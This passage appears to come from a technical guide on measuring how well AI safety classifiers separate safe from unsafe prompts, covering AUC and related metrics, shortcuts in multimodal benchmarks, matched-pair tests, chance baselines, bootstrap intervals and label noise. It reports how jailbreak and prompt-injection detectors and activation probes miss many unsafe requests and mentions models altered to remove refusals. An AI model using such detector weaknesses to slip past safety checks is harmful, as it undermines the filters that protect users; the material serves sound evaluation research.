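|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 0.869 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 | 0.25 |
| Half replaced with trivial prompts | 0.934 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.125 |
| Only those scoring 0.3 or more | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.232 | 0.50 |

Every unsafe prompt scores higher than every trivial one, so if trivial prompts make up a share q of the safe class, AUC is q + (1 − q) × 0.8685, which reaches 0.99 when q is 92%. Trivial prompts also shrink the differences in AUC between classifiers. The three-level classifier from the discussion of partial AUC has an AUC about 0.08 lower than the five-level one. If half of the safe prompts were trivial for both classifiers, the difference would be about 0.04.

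Trivial prompts belong in a test set meant to estimate FPR on ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless and easy to classify. But a high AUC on such a set is weak evidence that the classifier can separate safe from unsafe borderline requests.

The choice of unsafe prompts also affects the values. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that scores each prompt by the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and those of a fixed collection of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. The test prompts were English prompts from four benchmarks and machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

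| Benchmark | AUC, English | AUC, translated | TPR at 1% FPR, English | TPR at 1% FPR, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The top two benchmarks contain mostly standard attack templates, while JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0 contain many kinds of unsafe request. A developer who tested only on safe-guard-prompt-injection would conclude that the detector catches over 90% of English attacks with hardly any false alarms, but on Aegis 2.0 it catches about one in thirty. Alanova and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of the unsafe prompts. However, the benchmarks also have different safe prompts, so it is unclear from the study how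 much of the drop comes from each class. Overlap with the collection doesn't explain the best result, since the collection came from the training data of a different benchmark, prompt-injection-safety.

### Shortcuts in benchmarks

If the safe and unsafe examples in a benchmark come from different sources, a classifier can separate them by a feature unrelated to safety, known as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in five benchmarks that combine images with requests. They trained a linear classifier on simple colour statistics of the images, with no access to the requests or to any vision-language model. It reached an AUC of 1.000 on MMSafeAware, 0.989 on VLGuard and 0.895 on one part of MOSSBench. A high AUC on these benchmarks therefore does not prove that a classifier uses features related to safety.

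The colour statistics gave an AUC of only 0.593 on VSCBench and 0.586 on MSSBench, but a low AUC does not rule out other shortcuts. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that image size predicts the label in the chat part of MSSBench. Its safe images come from COCO, a standard photograph collection, while its unsafe images come from the web and tend to be larger. The rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" is right in 82.3% of cases, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models they tested.

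A benchmark can contain a shortcut that a given model doesn't use. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the images to the same size, the AUCs of the two top-ranked open models fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. They also released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule is right half the time. The 14 open models they tested ranked differently on this set than on the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.71). Part of that change may be noise, because 88 pairs are too few to detect small differences between models.

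Splitting a benchmark into training and test data can also create shortcuts. In MSSBench, several requests share each photograph. Zhang and colleagues found that after a split by request, 58.5% of the records shared an image with the training data. A file's size in bytes was then enough to recover every held-out label. This leak produced the highest TPRs among the probes they trained and tested on the same benchmark.

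Removing one shortcut from a test set can introduce another. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so the image alone gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. But a probe given the request with a plain gray image had an AUC of 0.965, higher than the 0.939 of a probe given the request with the photograph. Obvious danger words were not the main reason, since the AUC was 0.976 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 such words.

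One test design uses groups of four cases, pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that receives only the image gives both hazardous-scene cases the same score, but it can score them above the two safe-scene cases. Counting the tie as half, its AUC can therefore be as high as (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 5/6, or 0.83, even though it doesn't use the request. A classifier that receives only the request has the same limit.

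On these groups, an AUC should be compared with 0.83 rather than 0.5. Probes that used both the image and the request had AUCs of 0.980 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.954 for SmolVLM2. They also scored the unsafe case highest in 95.8% and 93.0% of the groups, respectively, whereas a classifier that sees only one input can do so in at most half.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, each unsafe example has a safe partner on the same topic, with similar wording or the same image. One prompt might ask for help deploying malware, while its partner asks for help analysing malware during an authorised investigation. A classifier that reacts only to the topic gives both prompts similar scores.

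Such a test allows two measures of ranking. Pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the unsafe example scores higher than its own partner. Pooled AUC compares every unsafe example with every safe one, including those on other topics. If the partners were chosen at random, the two measures would be equal on average. Pair ranking is higher than pooled AUC if some topics raise the scores of both partners. Similarly, the two languages with different score levels each had a perfect AUC separately, but their pooled AUC was low.

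In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on five language models. He trained each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. He then used two test sets. The broad set had 320 further harmful requests and the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, which often contain alarming words. The other set, Twin-70, had 70 matched pairs that language models wrote and Schwarz reviewed by hand.

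| Model | AUC, broad test | AUC, Twin-70 | Pair ranking, Twin-70 | TPR and FPR at old threshold | Balanced error at refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 100%, 99% | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 99%, 99% | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 94%, 81% | 0.229 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 100%, 97% | 0.286 |
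| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 94%, 69% | 0.229 |

At the old thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless prompts in Twin-70. For the last column, Schwarz chose a new threshold on four fifths of the pairs and measured the balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the FPR) on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had been tested once. Both members of a pair stayed together. Even the two best models had a balanced error of 23%. This is close to the 22% expected from two normal score distributions with equal spread and an AUC of 0.860, so a better threshold could hardly have helped Qwen 2.5 32B.

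The probes rank matched pairs accurately, which shows that they respond to more than the topic. An operator can't use this ranking directly, because a real request arrives without a matched partner to compare it with.

The broad test was easy even for a classifier based on word frequencies, with no language model, which had an AUC of 0.976 on it but 0.535 on Twin-70. Probes trained on matched pairs reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs for the three models that Schwarz tested, so the activations do contain information that separates harmful from harmless actions. However, word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same training, so the matched pairs still differ in their wording. This is partly because describing a harmful action takes different words from describing a harmless one, and perhaps partly because of the writing patterns of the models that wrote the pairs.

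### Splitting the gap between ranking and accuracy

A model can rank most pairs correctly and still label many examples wrongly. Barrios and Barrios measure this gap and divide it into three parts. Let R be the pair ranking, A the accuracy at the model's built-in threshold, and A* the accuracy at the best single threshold. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples,

R − A = (A* − A) + (AUC − A*) + (R − AUC).

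- The threshold part, A* − A, is the accuracy lost because the threshold is in the wrong place.
- The overlap part, AUC − A*, arises because picking the riskier of two examples is easier than labelling one example on its own. No threshold can remove it.
- The within-contrast part, R − AUC, is ranking ability that exists only between partners.

When unsafe examples tend to score higher, the best accuracy A* equals (1 + KS)/2, which is the lowest AUC a concave ROC curve with that KS can have. The overlap part is therefore the amount by which AUC exceeds this limit, and it can be negative only if the curve isn't concave. An overlap part of about 8 percentage points is expected for normally distributed scores with equal spread and an AUC between 0.77 and 0.90.

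Suppose the 200 prompts of the worked example form 100 pairs, and the unsafe prompt scores higher in 93 of them. With a threshold of 0.7, accuracy is 77.5%, which is 15.5 points below the 93% of pairs ranked correctly. The threshold part of this gap is 2.5 points, since a threshold of 0.5 would give an accuracy of 80%. The overlap part is 86.85 − 80 = 6.85 points, and the within-contrast part is 93 − 86.85 = 6.15 points.

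Why compare R with A rather than with L, the share of pairs in which both labels are right? Even random scores produce a large difference between R and L, because a model ranks half of the pairs correctly by luck but labels both partners correctly in at most a quarter. To correct for this, Barrios and Barrios swap the two true labels within each pair at random:

1. Let W be the share of pairs in which both of the model's labels are wrong. In the remaining pairs, exactly one is right, so A = ½ + (L − W)/2.
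2. After random swaps, the average of R is ½ and the average of L is (L + W)/2. The difference to expect by chance is therefore ½ − (L + W)/2.
3. Subtracting this from R − L leaves R − ½ − (L − W)/2, which is R − A.

They applied the split to 14 open vision-language models. On the 600 pairs in the chat part of MSSBench, where partners share a request and differ only in the image, the two best rankers had these results:

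| Quantity | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair ranking, R | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| AUC | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy at best threshold, A* | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy at built-in threshold, A | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Threshold part (points) | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Overlap part (points) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Within-contrast part (points) | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the best threshold because that threshold was chosen on the same examples used to measure accuracy. A threshold chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half closed 32% to 45% of the gap for these two models. The threshold part also depends on the prompt, and rewording the instructions moved it between 1.5 and 10.3 points for Qwen3.5-2B.

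The within-contrast part can be used when comparable examples are available. VSCBench has three safe and three unsafe images for each request, and Barrios and Barrios used the mean score of the six images as the threshold for that request. This raised average accuracy over the 14 models from 67.8% to 77.2%. The best single threshold for each model gave 70.0%. As a control, they shuffled images between requests, keeping three safe and three unsafe images in every group, and accuracy was only 70.3%. The method requires no labels, but it assumes that each group contains both safe and unsafe images. If every image in a group were safe, some would still score above the mean and be flagged.

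### Separation that appears by chance

Suppose a classifier's scores are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and we test it on 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. The scores for both classes come from the same distribution, but the two samples will differ by chance.

- AUC averages exactly 0.5. Its standard error, the typical distance from that average, is √((n + m + 1)/(12nm)) for classes of n and m examples. Here it is √(101/30,000) = 0.058.
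- For large samples, KS averages about 0.869 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where 0.869 is √(π/2) × ln 2, the mean of its limiting distribution. This gives 0.174. The exact average is 0.164, slightly lower because the gap can only be a multiple of 0.02.
- JS divergence over B bins averages about (B − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the total number of examples. The formula comes from the chi-squared distribution and gives 0.137 bits for 20 bins. It is a little too low for bins this small. If each bin holds exactly five scores, the average is 0.160 bits.
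- OVL over the same bins averages 0.63 instead of 1, because the rarer class in each bin has only 1.58 of the five scores on average.
- W1 is the area between the cumulative distributions. At a score t, the gap between them is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)(1/n + 1/m)), and the average size of a normal variable is 0.798 standard deviations. Integrating over t gives 0.798 × 0.2 × π/8 = 0.063.

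The same calculations for other sizes give these averages:

| Metric | True value | 10 per class | 50 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (standard error) | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.132) | 0.5 (0.058) | 0.5 (0.018) |
| KS | 0 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| OVL, 20 bins | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| JS, 20 bins (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| W1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

AUC is unbiased because random differences between samples can raise or lower it. When the safe and unsafe scores have the same distribution, the other four measures can only overstate the separation. With ten examples per class, each of the 20 bins holds a single score, so no bin contains both classes, and the overlap coefficient and Jensen-Shannon divergence indicate perfect separation for every classifier. Because the bias is larger on smaller test sets, comparing one classifier's KS on a small test set with another's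 on a large one is unfair.

A permutation baseline gives the chance value for any metric without a formula. The tester shuffles the labels among the examples, recomputes the metric and repeats this about 1,000 times. The average is the value expected from a useless classifier with the same class sizes, ties and bins as the real test. The p-value is the share of shuffles that reach the observed value. With 50 examples per class and no ties, about 4% of shuffles give a KS of 0.28 or more.

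For matched pairs, the shuffling should take the pairing into account. Swapping labels only within pairs, as in the derivation above, tests whether the classifier ranks partners better than chance. Schwarz instead shuffled partners among pairs of the same category, to test whether an unsafe prompt outranks its own partner more easily than it outranks another safe prompt of that category. It clearly did for four of the five probes, but the result for Qwen 2.5 32B was borderline (p = 0.0504).

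### Intervals for perfectly separated classes

Many researchers use the percentile bootstrap to estimate how precisely a test set measures separation. They draw a new sample from each class with replacement, keeping the class's original size, and recompute the metric. They repeat this 1,000 times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A permutation test shows only whether the separation exceeds chance.

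This method fails when the classes separate perfectly. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of language models when no labelled benchmark is available. One model questions the model under test in eight Norwegian scenarios, and another rates the conversations. Each complete run gets a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. To check the tool, the researchers compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove their refusals. AUC here is the chance that a run of the ordinary model scores higher than a run of its altered copy.

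There were ten ordinary and ten altered runs for each of 12 combinations of models. In five combinations, AUC was 1.000 with a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000. The interval has no width because every ordinary run outscored every altered one, so each of the 1,000 resamples had to give an AUC of 1. It does not mean that 20 runs left no uncertainty. KS, OVL and the JS divergence would also be the same in every resample, provided no bin mixed the two groups.

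A single overlapping run gives the interval some width. In one combination, one ordinary run had a low score, and AUC was 0.980 with an interval of 0.920 to 1.000. A resample leaves out this run with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and AUC is then 1.

We can derive a valid lower limit for perfectly separated classes as follows:

1. Before looking at the scores, match each of n safe examples with a random unsafe one.
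2. In each match, the unsafe example outscores the safe one with a probability equal to the true AUC. If the examples are independent, so are the matches.
3. All n matches therefore come out right with probability AUCⁿ. Perfect separation requires this, so its probability is at most AUCⁿ.
4. Any AUC for which AUCⁿ is below 5% is implausible. This gives a 95% lower limit of 0.05^(1/n).

If a classifier perfectly separates ten safe examples from ten unsafe ones, the interval for its AUC is 0.74 to 1. With perfect separation of 50 examples per class, the lower limit is 0.94, and a limit of 0.99 requires 299 per class. These limits can't be raised without further assumptions. For example, a classifier that scored 26% of unsafe examples below every safe one would have an AUC of 0.74, yet would separate ten from ten perfectly in 5% of tests. Assuming that the scores are normally distributed would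 give a higher limit, but a small test set can't confirm that assumption for the rare examples that matter most.

If two groups of ten scores came from the same distribution, the chance of them separating perfectly in the expected direction would be 1 in 184,756. Gautam and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that SimpleAudit responds to the removal of refusals, but much weaker evidence that it does so almost without error.

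Other fields have the same problem. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) uses one-sided intervals for logistic regression when the data separate completely, because the standard methods fail. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), on credit scores, warns that bootstrap intervals for AUC become less reliable with six or fewer defaults, or with ties. A sample of six allows at most 462 different resamples, while ten runs allow 92,378. A shortage of distinct resamples therefore does not explain SimpleAudit's intervals, and drawing more resamples would not help.

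Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals avoid the collapse for TPR and FPR. The Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests in Twin-70, and Schwarz reports an interval of 0.949 to 1.000 for its TPR.

### Related prompts

The calculations so far treat examples as independent, but test sets often contain paraphrases, translations or several requests about one image. Suppose 100 unsafe prompts consist of ten attack templates with ten paraphrases each, and the scores within a template have a correlation of 0.5. These prompts estimate the average score only as precisely as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent prompts would, so a confidence interval calculated as if all 100 were independent will be far too narrow.

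The remedy is to resample whole groups. A bootstrap draw picks templates with replacement and takes all the prompts of each chosen template. Schwarz drew whole pairs from Twin-70. Barrios and Barrios grouped MSSBench cases linked by a shared image or pair, and VSCBench images by request. In a permutation test, if all paraphrases of a template have the same label, the tester should also shuffle labels between templates rather than between prompts.

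The groups also determine what variation an interval covers. SimpleAudit's runs all used the same eight scenarios, so its intervals reflect only how much results vary when those scenarios are run again. More runs of the same scenarios couldn't show how much the results would change with eight different ones.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors make classifiers look worse. Let α be the share of examples labelled unsafe that are really safe, and β the share labelled safe that are really unsafe. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, each labelled class is a mixture of the true ones, and the gap between the cumulative distributions shrinks by a factor of 1 − α − β at every score. KS, W1 and 1 − OVL shrink by the same factor, and

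measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½).

If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, the worked example's AUC falls from 0.869 to 0.832, KS from 0.60 to 0.54 and W1 from 0.386 to 0.347, while OVL rises from 0.40 to 0.46. JS divergence falls the most, from 0.358 to 0.280 bits. A perfect classifier would have a measured AUC of 0.95. Its FPR would appear to be 5% at the correct threshold, so no evaluation with these labels could confirm an FPR of 1%.

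Label errors related to the scores can instead make the classes look better separated than they are. If a model similar to the classifier wrote the labels, both may make the same mistakes, and the test would count those mistakes as correct. An AUC of 0.99 on labels with a known error rate of 5% in each class would therefore be suspicious.

Schwarz checked how much his results depended on his own labels by having GPT-5.6 Sol judge all 900 prompts from his four sets of matched pairs without seeing those labels. It agreed with 94.2% of them. Removing every pair in which it contradicted a label left 432 of 450 pairs and changed no AUC by more than 0.023, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the drop from the broad test. However, a language model could make the same errors as the human reviewer. MSSBench's labels have been checked less, as an annotator for Barrios and Barrios reviewed only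 20 of them.

If testers know or can estimate the error rates, they can solve the formula above for the true AUC. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) develops a more general method for imperfect labels, which also models how the ratio of the two score densities depends on the score. In its simulations, when this model fitted the data poorly, the bootstrap intervals for AUC contained the true value noticeably less often than they should. Relabelling a random sample of the test set by hand is slower, but it doesn't need such a model and also shows whether the errors are related to the scores.
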